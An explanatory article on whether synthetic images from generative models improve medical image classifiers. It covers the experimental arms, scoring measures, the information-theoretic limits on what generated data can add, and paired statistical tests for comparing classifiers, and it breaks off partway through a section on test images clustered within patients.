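# Does synthetic training data improve medical image classifiers? The evidence and the statistical tests

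## The claim and the experiment that tests it

A medical image classifier predicts a diagnosis, or the probability of one, from a scan or photograph of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a picture of the retina. It learns from images that doctors have labelled, and it usually needs a great many. Since at least 2018, researchers have added synthetic images, made by a generative AI model, to these training sets. Many papers report that the classifier then performs better on images from real patients. To test this, researchers train the classifier once with the synthetic images and once without, then compare the two versions on real images that neither was trained on. The main difficulty is deciding what can be concluded from a difference between the two scores.

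Researchers generate synthetic medical images because real data are scarce. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical image datasets and found that most hold only thousands of images, while the collections used to train general-purpose vision models run to billions. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 160 studies, lists the usual reasons for the shortage: some conditions are rare, privacy rules restrict sharing, storage is fragmented, and labelling is laborious. Labelling also depends on radiologists' time and judgement (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*).

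Existing images are also unbalanced, with few examples of rare findings and very few from some groups of patients. Among the chest X-rays that Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) used in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, 45,102 came from White patients and 2,452 from Asian patients. A generator is appealing because it can, in principle, produce more of the kinds of images that are scarce.

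### From real images to a test score

A generator produces the synthetic images, and a separate diagnostic model, the downstream classifier, trains wholly or partly on them. The classifier's performance on real patients is what matters.

Most generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random noise into images, and the other learns to tell those images from real ones. Training continues until the fakes become hard to spot. A diffusion model is trained on real images that are gradually covered in noise, and it learns to reverse the process. It can then generate a new image from pure noise. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found GANs in 119 of their 160 studies and diffusion models in 28, though diffusion models have become more common in recent years.

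Moroianu and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, using about 68,000 chest X-rays and their written reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They prompted the adapted model with report texts, varying the patient's sex, age and race. They discarded images that failed an automatic check of those attributes and kept 565,154. The report texts also supplied the disease labels, so no radiologist had to read the new images. They then trained classifiers and tested them on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions.

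That last step needs a held-out test set of real images that were not used to train, select or tune either the generator or the classifier. It is easy to forget to withhold the test images from the generator as well as the classifier.

Each training condition in the comparison is an arm. Five are common:

- Real only. The classifier trains on real images and nothing else.
- Real plus classical augmentation. The training set also includes altered copies of the real images: flipped, rotated, shifted or rescaled. This costs almost nothing, so synthetic images have to beat it to be worth the trouble.
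- Real plus synthetic. Generated images join the real ones. The synthetic-to-real ratio is the number of synthetic images per real training image; one to one is a common choice, and some studies go to ten.
- Synthetic only. The classifier sees no real image of the disease until the test. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, did this with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator that they prompted for X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs.
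- Synthetic pretraining, then real. The classifier trains first on synthetic images and afterwards on real ones alone. Besides Moroianu and colleagues, *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) used this arm, and its results improved as the synthetic set grew fivefold.

Readers need to check whether a paper's "real only" arm includes classical augmentation, because augmentation can change the result more than the synthetic images do.

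### Scoring a classifier

The standard measures are all calculated from a table of right and wrong answers. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) work through such a table for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They counted a woman as high risk if that probability was 10% or more. The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier.

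| | Model: high risk | Model: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant (434 women) | 414 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Benign (460 women) | 164 false positives | 296 true negatives |

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of malignant tumours that the model puts at high risk | 414/434 = 0.95 |
| Specificity | share of benign tumours that it puts at low risk | 296/460 = 0.64 |
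| Accuracy | share of all women it classifies correctly | 710/894 = 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of high-risk women with a malignant tumour (414/578 = 0.72) | 0.82 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the model's probabilities without setting a threshold. If every woman with a malignant tumour is paired with every woman with a benign one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the malignant case the higher probability. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91.

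Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree here because about half the tumours were malignant. They can differ widely when disease is rare. If 5 patients in 100 are ill, a classifier that calls everybody healthy has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class counts as "positive". Swapping the labels in the table above gives the same predictions an F1 of 0.76.

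Researchers often generate extra synthetic images of a rare disease, and a classifier trained on them will tend to diagnose that disease more often. Sensitivity then rises and specificity falls, even if the classifier is no better at telling sick from healthy. AUROC depends only on the ranking of patients, so a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a check that the probabilities match observed frequencies, and a measure of clinical usefulness. They advise against F1. The field mostly does not follow these recommendations. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues counted 104 uses of accuracy and 55 of the area under the curve.

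### The gain and its uncertainty

The gain is the score of the arm with synthetic images minus the score of the real-only arm, on the same real test images:

gain = score(with synthetic) − score(real only)

On the MIMIC-CXR test images, the classifier that Moroianu and colleagues trained only on real images had an AUROC of 0.772. Adding all 565,000 synthetic images to the real ones gave 0.770 (−0.002), training on the synthetic images alone gave 0.756 (−0.016), and pretraining on them before using the real ones gave 0.798 (+0.026). The same synthetic images lowered or raised AUROC depending on how they were used, so the claim that "synthetic data helped" is incomplete without specifying the training method. The paper describes the rise from 0.772 to 0.798 as 3.3%, a relative increase that readers could mistake for 3.3 points.

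Chance affects any gain measured on a finite test set, and three statistical terms describe how large that effect might be. The definitions below follow *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference and every other assumption of the test held. The p-value for the gain of −0.002 was 0.67, so if the two arms were equally good, about two in three repeats of the experiment would show a gap at least that large. This does not mean there is a 67% chance that the arms are equal, and a large p-value does not establish that they are. Peng and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.877 for pneumonia from synthetic X-rays and 0.908 from the same number of real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. That result is compatible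 with equal performance, but also with synthetic X-rays being worse.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data at the conventional 0.05 level. If researchers computed such intervals in many sound studies, about 95% of them would contain the true value. An interval for the gain is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large or small the gain could plausibly be.

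Power is the probability, before a study starts, that its statistical test will detect a gain of a stated size if the gain is real. Small test sets give low power. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, yet only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test. Their median test set had 500 images, and their median difference in accuracy was 0.01, or five images. In the team's simulations, substantiating a difference that small required a test set at least eight times larger.

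Trained people often get these terms wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found the same misreadings among students, researchers and statistics teachers.

### Three claims that look alike

"Synthetic images improved our classifier" can mean at least three things, each needing different evidence. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) drew the underlying distinction between comparing two classifiers and comparing two learning algorithms, which are different problems. A classifier assigns an input to a class, while a learning algorithm builds a classifier from a set of examples.

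The trained-model claim is that one particular classifier, with its weights fixed, outperforms another. Dietterich's example is a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells and wants to ship the most accurate classifier it has. Supporting this claim requires sampling many test patients but no retraining. In practice, that means using one test set large enough to represent future patients.

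The recipe claim is that training with synthetic images gives better classifiers on average than training without them. A recipe covers everything from the choice of generator to the last processing step, and small steps can matter. When Peng and colleagues cropped the watermarks and margins off their synthetic X-rays, AUROC on one test set rose from 0.643 to 0.792. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that a complete training pipeline, with all its random choices, returns a single predictor. One run per arm therefore samples each recipe only once, and adding test patients cannot make up for the missing runs. To support the recipe claim, researchers have to repeat the training in both arms, including the generator's training and the selection of training patients, and see whether the gain persists.

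Most papers on synthetic images need the recipe claim, that the training method itself improves classifiers, even if they don't state it explicitly. This is because readers will usually try the method on their own images rather than install the trained network.

The general claim is that generated images help medical classifiers across the field. Testing it requires repeating the whole experiment across diseases, types of scan, hospitals and generators, because a hundred training runs on one dataset are still evidence from only one dataset. Dietterich called the question of which algorithm does better in new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. He also warned that counting wins across datasets ignores how uncertain each win is.

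### The liver-lesion study of 2018

Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018) made an early and concrete version of the claim in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*. They had CT images of 182 liver lesions from Sheba Medical Center in Israel: 53 cysts, 64 metastases (cancers spread from elsewhere) and 65 hemangiomas (benign tumours of blood vessels). They used a small neural network to sort cropped images of the lesions into these three classes. They divided the patients into three groups, trained the network on two and tested it on the third, then rotated the groups so that every lesion was tested once.

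Without augmentation, the network classified 57% of lesions correctly. Classical augmentation raised this to 78.6%, and adding more altered copies didn't improve it further. The team then trained a separate GAN for each type of lesion and added the synthetic images in six different amounts. The best amount, 3,000 synthetic images per fold, gave 85.7%. The abstract calls 78.6% and 85.7% "sensitivity", but each is the average of the three classes' sensitivities weighted by class size, which equals accuracy.

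The gain is thus 7.1 percentage points over classical augmentation, the proper baseline. Compared with no augmentation, it would have been 28.7 points. The number of correctly classified lesions rose from 143 to 156, an increase of 13 (eight metastases, four hemangiomas and one cyst).

The study comes closest to supporting the trained-model claim, but the support is weak. The 182 answers in each arm come from three networks, each tested on about 60 lesions. The published tables give totals but do not show which lesions changed. The same totals would arise if the synthetic images corrected 13 errors and caused none, or if they corrected 39 and caused 26, which would be much weaker evidence of an improvement. The headline score also uses the amount of synthetic images that performed best, out of six amounts, on those same lesions. A second type of GAN reached only 81.3%, a gain of about five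 lesions. The shorter conference version, Frid-Adar, Klang and colleagues (2018), *Synthetic Data Augmentation using GAN for Improved Liver Lesion Classification*, describes the results as "significantly" improved without naming a test.

Testing the recipe claim would have required repeated training, and the study reports none. The three rotations trained on different sets of patients, but any two shared half their training data, and the team published only the pooled result, so we can't tell how much the 7.1-point difference would change if the experiment were repeated. Data from one hospital and one organ cannot settle the general claim. Frid-Adar and colleagues wrote that they believed other medical problems could benefit from the approach, which was a fair way to put it in 2018.

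## Theory: when generated images can add anything

The GANs in the liver-lesion study trained only on lesions that the classifier was already using, so an ideal learner could have learned nothing from the generated images that it couldn't learn from the lesions themselves. Generated images may still help in practice, because neural networks are not ideal learners and many generators have trained on far more than the classifier's own training set. Whether they help depends on quantities that theory can define but researchers can rarely measure.

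### The sceptical argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The generator's only source of information about the disease is the n real training images. The random numbers that go into each new image have nothing to do with the disease.
2. Processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data.
3. The classifier already has the same n images.
4. The classifier is an ideal learner, which extracts everything that the n images reveal about the disease.

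If all four hold, synthetic images are redundant, however many there are and however realistic they look.

The data processing inequality is a theorem stating that processing data adds no information. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply it to synthetic data in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Let X be the thing to be learned, D the data, and Z anything computed from D with the help of random numbers. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper is about language models, but the theorem holds for any kind of data.

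In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) derive a related result for statistical estimates. If an estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, no number of synthetic samples can reduce its variance below the limit set by the real sample. They compare generation to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail.

In practice the training images are never quite the only source of information, because every generator has assumptions built in. A network that favours smooth distributions fills the gaps between its training cases. If the true distribution is also smooth, this adds correct information that the cases alone did not contain. Particle physicists have measured this effect. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) showed on simple artificial distributions that a generator's output can be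 worth more, statistically, than its training sample. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) reports that, for a network trained on 100 points, the first 100 generated points were worth about 100 real ones, the next 900 were together worth another 100, and the entire output was worth fewer than 300.

Medical images are much more complicated than these distributions, and smoothness only helps with cases that lie between known ones. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) points out that a network cannot learn distinctive features that its training data lack. If none of the 53 cysts in the liver study had a calcified wall, the GAN had no way to learn what one looks like.

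### Replies to the argument

**Real classifiers are not ideal learners.** *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an encrypted message. It contains the same information as the plain text, but a human reader can use it only after decryption. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. Computation can evidently help a learner use information it already has. Classical augmentation relies on this. Rotating a photograph of a mole adds no patients, but it teaches the network that orientation doesn't matter. Synthetic images might do something similar. Finzi and colleagues caution, though, that the structure a model extracts from data need not be relevant to any particular task.

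*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) shows that the gain from synthetic images can't exceed the excess risk of a classifier trained only on real images. Excess risk is the gap between that classifier's error rate and the lowest error rate possible for its type of network, which nobody knows in practice. If the classifier is wrong 12% of the time and the best network of its type would be wrong 10% of the time, synthetic images can reduce the error rate by at most 2 percentage points.

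**The generator may have learned from other data.** Moroianu and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge collection of general images. In Li and colleagues' terms, an outside signal S raises the limit from I(X; D) to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), where the added term is the information S gives about X beyond the data. Pretraining is one such signal, and a radiologist who throws out implausible images would be another. For biomedical data, *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise treats accuracy with real training data as an upper limit for training on synthetic data alone, unless the generator was pretrained on another dataset.

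Such a gain is genuine, but it comes from the other data. Kua and Song cite work on natural images in which real pictures retrieved from the generator's pretraining collection matched or beat the generated ones. A hospital that can obtain the other scans may do better to train on them directly. Where privacy rules forbid that, a generator may be the only way to share some of the information in the scans.

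**Synthetic images can regularise training.** Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting chance features of its training set. It adds some bias (systematic error) to reduce variance (scatter from one training set to the next). The limit that Huang and colleagues derived applies only to unbiased estimates, so it doesn't rule out gains from regularisation, and their own experiment showed such a gain. A diffusion model trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion gave estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation. After that the improvement levelled off. Extra samples remove sampling noise, but they can't remove the generator's bias or the errors it inherited from a small training set.

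**Rebalancing the classes is the weakest argument for adding synthetic images.** In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) prove that adding synthetic cases of a rare class makes a well-calibrated classifier multiply every patient's odds of disease by the same constant. It also distorts those odds unless the generator reproduces the rare class exactly. If 2% of patients are ill and synthetic cases make the classes equal in size, the constant is 49. Because the constant is the same for every patient, it leaves AUROC unchanged. Class weighting, which counts each real rare case more heavily during training, has the same effect without a generator, as does moving the decision threshold. Across 91 methods, the median gain in F1 over the best of these simple alternatives was below 0.01. According to *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), the error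 from a biased generator does not shrink as real data accumulate.

Hassanat and colleagues worked mostly with tabular data from medicine, finance and other fields, not images. An image network might learn better features from varied synthetic images of a rare disease than from the same few real ones repeated. That gain would come from regularisation or pretraining, though, and researchers would need a comparison arm trained with class weights to detect it.

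### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know the average of some measurement in a patient population, scaled so that its variance is 1. They have n = 100 real cases, and the mean of those cases has an expected squared error of 1/n = 0.010. They also have a generator that learned from other patients and can produce unlimited synthetic cases. Its mean is wrong by an amount b. They give the synthetic mean a weight w and the real mean a weight 1 − w. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the combination is

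error = (1 − w)²/n + w²b²

The first term is variance from the small real sample, and the second is bias from the generator. The error is smallest when

w = (1/n) / (1/n + b²)

| Generator's bias b | Best weight w | Error at best weight | Error at equal weights | Error from synthetic cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0020 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
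| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0250 | 0.0900 |

The good generator cuts the error from 0.010 to 0.002. The poor one cuts it to 0.009 at best, and giving it equal weight raises the error to 0.025, two and a half times the error with no synthetic data.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse a general version of this problem. They find that the best weight always gives some improvement, however bad the surrogate data. They trace this to Stein's paradox, a classic result that shrinking an estimate towards an arbitrary point can reduce its error. But the best weight depends on the bias b, which researchers don't know. If they did, they could subtract it. Jain and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by cross-validation, which means scoring several weights on real data left out of training. In an example from *Statistical Inference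 with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), the best weight on the generated estimate is 0.20. A calculation that ignores bias and considers only variance gives 0.96, which makes the error nearly four times that of the estimate from real data alone.

Imaging studies often skip the weighting and just pool the images, so the synthetic-to-real ratio does the job of w. For m pooled synthetic cases, Jain and colleagues' formula becomes

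error = (m/(n + m))² b² + 1/(n + m)

With n = 100 and b = 0.1, adding 100 synthetic cases lowers the error from 0.010 to 0.0075. Adding 300 lowers it only to 0.0081, and with an unlimited number the error returns to 0.010. The best ratio for these values is therefore one to one. With b = 0.3, the best number is about 6 synthetic cases per 100 real ones, and the gain is negligible.

Synthetic cases also help less when the real sample is larger. With b = 0.05 and the best weight, they cut the error by 80% when n = 100 but by only 29% when n = 1,000.

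All of these gains require the generator's errors to be independent of the real sample's. If the generator was trained on the same 100 cases and reproduces their mean exactly, the combination equals the real mean at every w, and the mean squared error stays at 0.010. Worse, a researcher who counted 9,900 such synthetic cases as new patients would report a standard error of 0.01 when the true one is 0.1.

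### *Beyond Real Data*: the trade-off for trained models

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, extend this trade-off from a simple mean to a trained model. Their model minimises

(1 − λ) × (average loss on N real cases) + λ × (expected loss on synthetic cases)

where λ plays the part of w. The second half is an expectation, so the analysis treats synthetic data as unlimited and free of sampling noise. They chose this simplification because the standard bounds put the best amount of synthetic data at either zero or infinity, which is not what experiments find.

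Their main theorem needs several assumptions. The model's output must change gradually as the image changes. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Real images can't be too thinly spread. The theorem also requires enough real cases, a low best achievable error, and a generator that is already fairly close to reality. It assumes that the synthetic distribution stays fixed when one training image changes, which is reasonable for a generator trained on separate data but not for one fitted to the classifier's own training images.

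Under these assumptions, and up to a constant factor,

expected error ≲ R* + λξW + (1 − λ)S

R* is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach. W is the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic images, roughly the least change that would turn one distribution into the other, and ξ is a constant. S reflects how much the trained model could change if one real case were replaced, and it shrinks as N or λ grows. Raising λ therefore increases the second term and reduces the third, which makes the bound U-shaped. If W is zero, the best λ is 1, which means generating as much as possible.

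The bound is loose for images. The more independent ways the images can vary, the more slowly S shrinks as N grows. If they could vary in 30 independent ways, a hundredfold increase in N would reduce S by at most a quarter.

For kernel regression, a simpler method that fits smooth functions, the team derived an explicit best ratio:

best synthetic-to-real ratio ≈ constant × ((D + σ²) / (N × D))^k, with k close to 1/4

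D is the discrepancy between the true function and the generator's version of it, and σ² is the noise in the data. The ratio falls slowly, roughly halving when the number of real cases grows sixteenfold, and rises as the generator improves. Oddly, it never reaches zero, however bad the generator. When N is 10,000, it levels off near 0.1 times the constant, so the formula can't identify cases where synthetic data should be left out.

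Shidani and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. The first used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with 500 real training images and a diffusion model as the generator. Accuracy rose as they added synthetic images from the best generator, but levelled off or fell when the images came from deliberately noisier generators.

The medical experiment used brain MRI from patients with multiple sclerosis. The task was segmentation (outlining the lesions), so the results are only indirect evidence about diagnostic classifiers. The team trained on 100 scans (about 4,500 slices), varied the ratio from 0.25 to 8, and measured the loss on 20 further scans. Loss fell and then rose as the ratio increased, with the best ratio near 2. Noisier generators gave a sharper U-shaped curve and a lower best ratio. Adding real scans instead reduced the loss throughout.

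In both experiments, the generator had trained on real images that the downstream model never saw. For the MRI task, these included the rest of the scans from the same source, in a dataset of more than 200,000. The results therefore fit the reply about outside data, but they can't show that a generator trained on only the same 100 scans would have helped. Both sets of scores also come from validation data, not a separate test set.

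The agreement between formula and experiment depends on how the pixel values are scaled. For the MRI data, the formula gave a best ratio of 1.958, very close to the observed 2. When Shidani and colleagues normalised the pixel values, it gave 0.12. Rescaling the pixels does not change what the scans show, so researchers can't yet use the formula to choose a ratio. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation.

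### What theory predicts, and how far to trust it

The worked example and the bounds show the same broad pattern. There is often a best ratio of generated to real images, images from poor generators do harm when they get too much weight, and gains are larger when real data are few.

Kua and Song looked for this pattern in the case the sceptical argument covers, where the generator sees only the classifier's own training images. Building on *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023), they derived a bound in which the harm from synthetic images grows with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any event. The benefit of a larger training set is at most of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of real images. 1/√n is 0.1 for 100 real images but only 0.013 for the 6,306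 training images in DermaMNIST, one of their two medical datasets. The generator therefore has to match the real distribution more closely as the number of real images grows.

Nobody can compute that distance for images, so Kua and Song instead measured the largest gap between a classifier's error on real test images and its error on generated ones. On five of their six datasets, generators with a larger gap tended to help less. The prediction that weaker classifiers gain more had less support. It held on the two CIFAR datasets, but on DermaMNIST the pattern reversed for two of the four generators, and ResNet-18, which had gained least on CIFAR, gained most.

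Such a reversal doesn't contradict the theory, because an upper limit on a gain doesn't predict how much of it a classifier will achieve. Every bound here has the same problem, since adding synthetic images can lower the upper bound on a classifier's error while its actual error rises, or the reverse. A hospital deciding whether to use a particular generator would need to know the generator's bias for that disease. The only way to find out is to compare the generated images with images from real patients, or to train classifiers on the generated images and test them on real patients.

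## Comparing two classifiers on the same real test images

Any gain depends partly on which real images are in the test set. Researchers use a case-level test to judge whether the choice of images alone could explain the gain. It treats these images as a random sample and the two trained networks as fixed, so it can support the trained-model claim, that one particular classifier outperforms another.

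Take an invented example of typical size. The test set has 500 images. The classifier trained with synthetic images is right on 430 of them (86%) and the real-only classifier on 425 (85%). Those totals leave out how often the two classifiers agree, which a table with four cells supplies:

| | Real-only arm right | Real-only arm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arm right | 405 | 25 | 430 |
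| Synthetic arm wrong | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The arms differ on 45 disputed images, which one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. The other 455 images favour neither arm.

Four tests cover most comparisons of two classifiers on the same real test images. All four hold the two networks fixed, but they differ in what else they hold fixed and in which performance measures they suit.

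| Test | Measures it suits | What varies by chance | What else stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | accuracy, sensitivity, specificity | which arm is right on each disputed image | the number of disputed images |
| Paired permutation test | any score, including F1 | which arm each output belongs to | the test images and the two outputs for each |
| Paired bootstrap | any score | which images are in the test set | the size of the test set |
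| DeLong's test | AUROC | which diseased and healthy images are in the test set | the number of each |

### McNemar's test

If the two classifiers were equally accurate, each disputed image would be as likely to favour one arm as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that 45 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 20. With b for the images that only the synthetic arm gets right and c for those that only the real-only arm gets right, the simplest version is

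z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 5 / √45 = 0.75

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, so this result is far from significant. To reach significance, the 45 disputed images would have to split at least 30 to 15, a gain of 3 percentage points.

The p-value depends on the version of the test. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.55, as does a version with a "continuity correction". The simple formula above gives 0.46, as does the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. When there was no true difference and the tests allowed 5% false positives, the exact test produced only 2% on average, so it is more likely than necessary to miss a real difference.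 The simple formula never went above 5.4%, and mid-p never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the simple formula and mid-p, and advise against the exact and corrected versions in any situation. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, also notes that mid-p is often preferred for small and moderate samples.

The choice of test version can matter when the p-value is near the significance threshold. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, a study of 161 myeloma patients, the simple formula gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053. In the example here, no version comes close to significance.

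The confidence interval comes from the standard error of the gain, which is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 25/500) / 500 = 0.0134

so the gain is 1.0 percentage point with a 95% interval of about −1.6 to +3.6. The data are compatible with synthetic images that cost the classifier more than a point of accuracy and with synthetic images that add more than three.

If the two arms had been tested on separate sets of 500 images, the interval would be much wider, from −3.4 to +5.4, because one set might happen to be harder than the other. Dietterich says researchers should never use the unpaired comparison of two proportions, because it can also give too many false positives.

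McNemar's test needs b and c, which papers seldom report and readers can't work out from the totals. For example, the published totals of the 2018 liver-lesion study are consistent with 13 errors corrected and none caused, which gives p = 0.0003 by the simple formula, but also with 39 corrected and 26 caused, which gives p = 0.11.

Researchers can also use the test to compare sensitivity, by applying it to the diseased images only, and specificity, by applying it to the healthy ones. Testing both is worthwhile when the synthetic images show a rare disease, because training on those images can raise one and lower the other.

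### The paired permutation test

F1 can't be broken down into right and wrong answers on single images, so McNemar's test doesn't apply to it. A permutation test does, and it uses the same coin-toss idea:

1. Calculate the gain from the real results.
2. For each test image, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two classifiers' outputs for that image.
3. Recalculate both scores and the gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled gains that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

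When the score is accuracy, swapping the two classifiers' answers on an image changes nothing if both are right or both are wrong, so only the 45 images that exactly one classifier got right affect the result. The permutation test therefore gives the same p-value as McNemar's exact test, 0.55, apart from a small error from the limited number of shuffles.

The permutation test assumes that if synthetic images made no difference, the two classifiers' outputs would be interchangeable. This assumption can mislead when comparing AUROC, because two classifiers may rank patients equally well while one gives higher probabilities throughout. Swapping their raw outputs would then distort both rankings. Converting each classifier's outputs to ranks before swapping avoids the problem.

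Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2025), in *PathDiff*, built a diffusion model that generates microscope images of tissue from a map of the cells, a written description or both. They then trained a network to outline and classify cell nuclei on real images, with and without an equal number of synthetic ones. On real test images, adding the synthetic images raised the classification F1 from 0.783 to 0.816 on one dataset, from 0.761 to 0.805 on another and from 0.665 to 0.712 on a third. They used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain these gains, swapping the method labels within each test example in 1,000 trials, and obtained p-values below 0.05.

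That is better evidence than most papers in this field offer, and the test suits the measure. It supports the claim that these particular trained networks differ on images like these. But the swapping treats the test examples, which are small patches of tissue, as independent. Patches from the same patient tend to look alike, so if many test patches came from the same patients, the true p-values would be higher.

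### The paired bootstrap

A permutation test gives a p-value but no direct measure of how large the gain might be. The bootstrap gives both by resampling the existing test set to imitate drawing new ones.

The procedure in *pROC*, a software package for comparing ROC curves, is typical. The program draws a new test set from the original at random, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the difference between the two classifiers' AUROCs on this set. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error of the gain. Dividing the observed gain by this standard error gives a z-value, as in McNemar's test. Researchers can also sort the 2,000 differences and use the range of the middle 95% as a confidence interval.

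Both classifiers must be scored on the same resampled images in every round. Resampling them separately would ignore the pairing and widen the interval. By default, *pROC* also keeps the numbers of diseased and healthy images fixed, which prevents a round from ending up with hardly any diseased images.

For accuracy, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula, −1.6 to +3.6 points in the example. It is most useful for measures without a simple formula, such as F1, balanced accuracy or an AUROC averaged over several diseases. But it can't make up for a small sample. If a test set has eight images of a rare disease, every round draws from the same eight, and the interval is often too narrow.

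### DeLong's test for AUROC

AUROC compares each diseased image with each healthy one, so every image appears in many pairs and the pairs are not independent. DeLong's test accounts for this without resampling. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026) explains that the test divides the difference between the two AUROCs by an estimated standard error and applies only to tasks with two possible outcomes.

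The standard error comes from scoring each image separately. For a diseased image, take the share of healthy images to which the classifier gives a lower probability of disease. The average of these shares over all diseased images is the AUROC. Do this for both classifiers and record how much the share changes from one to the other. Then do the same for each healthy image, using the share of diseased images that score above it. If the test set has m diseased and k healthy images, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of these changes among the diseased and the healthy images, then

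standard error of the gain = √(V₁/m + V₂/k)

A large test set can still be uninformative if few of its images show disease. Suppose 50 of the 500 test images show disease, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.10 among the diseased images and 0.05 among the healthy ones. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.0143, so an AUROC gain has to reach about 0.028 to be significant. Doubling the number of healthy images takes 450 more and lowers the standard error only to 0.0142, while doubling the number of diseased images takes 50 more and lowers it to 0.0103. Researchers who want to measure how synthetic images affect the classification of a rare disease should therefore focus on finding more real test cases of that disease.

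### How many test images a one-point gain requires

The 500 images in the example were never likely to settle the matter. If the true gain is one point and the classifiers disagree on 9% of images, a study of this size has only about a 12% chance of a significant result. Researchers can work out the necessary number before they start, using a formula that Connor published in 1987 and for which Zarathu provides code. For 80% power at the two-sided 0.05 level,

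n = ((1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)) / g)²

where g is the true gain and d is the share of disputed images. With g = 0.01 and d = 0.09, n is about 7,000. The number falls steeply as the gain grows. A two-point gain requires about 1,760 images, and a three-point gain about 780.

The number also depends on d, the share of disputed cases, which nobody knows before training both classifiers. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, d can be as low as the difference in accuracy, if the better test is right on every case the other gets right, and as high as the share expected if the two tests erred independently. For accuracies of 86% and 85%, that range is 1% to about 25%. Two networks of the same design that share most of their training images will usually make many of the same mistakes, which keeps d low. Researchers can estimate d by training a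 pilot pair and comparing their answers on validation images.

### Several images from one patient

All the calculations so far assume that the test images are independent. Medical test sets often break this assumption, because one patient contributes several X-rays, slices or photographs. If a classifier misreads one of them, it will probably misread the next.

With m images per patient, the effective number of independent images is

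n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

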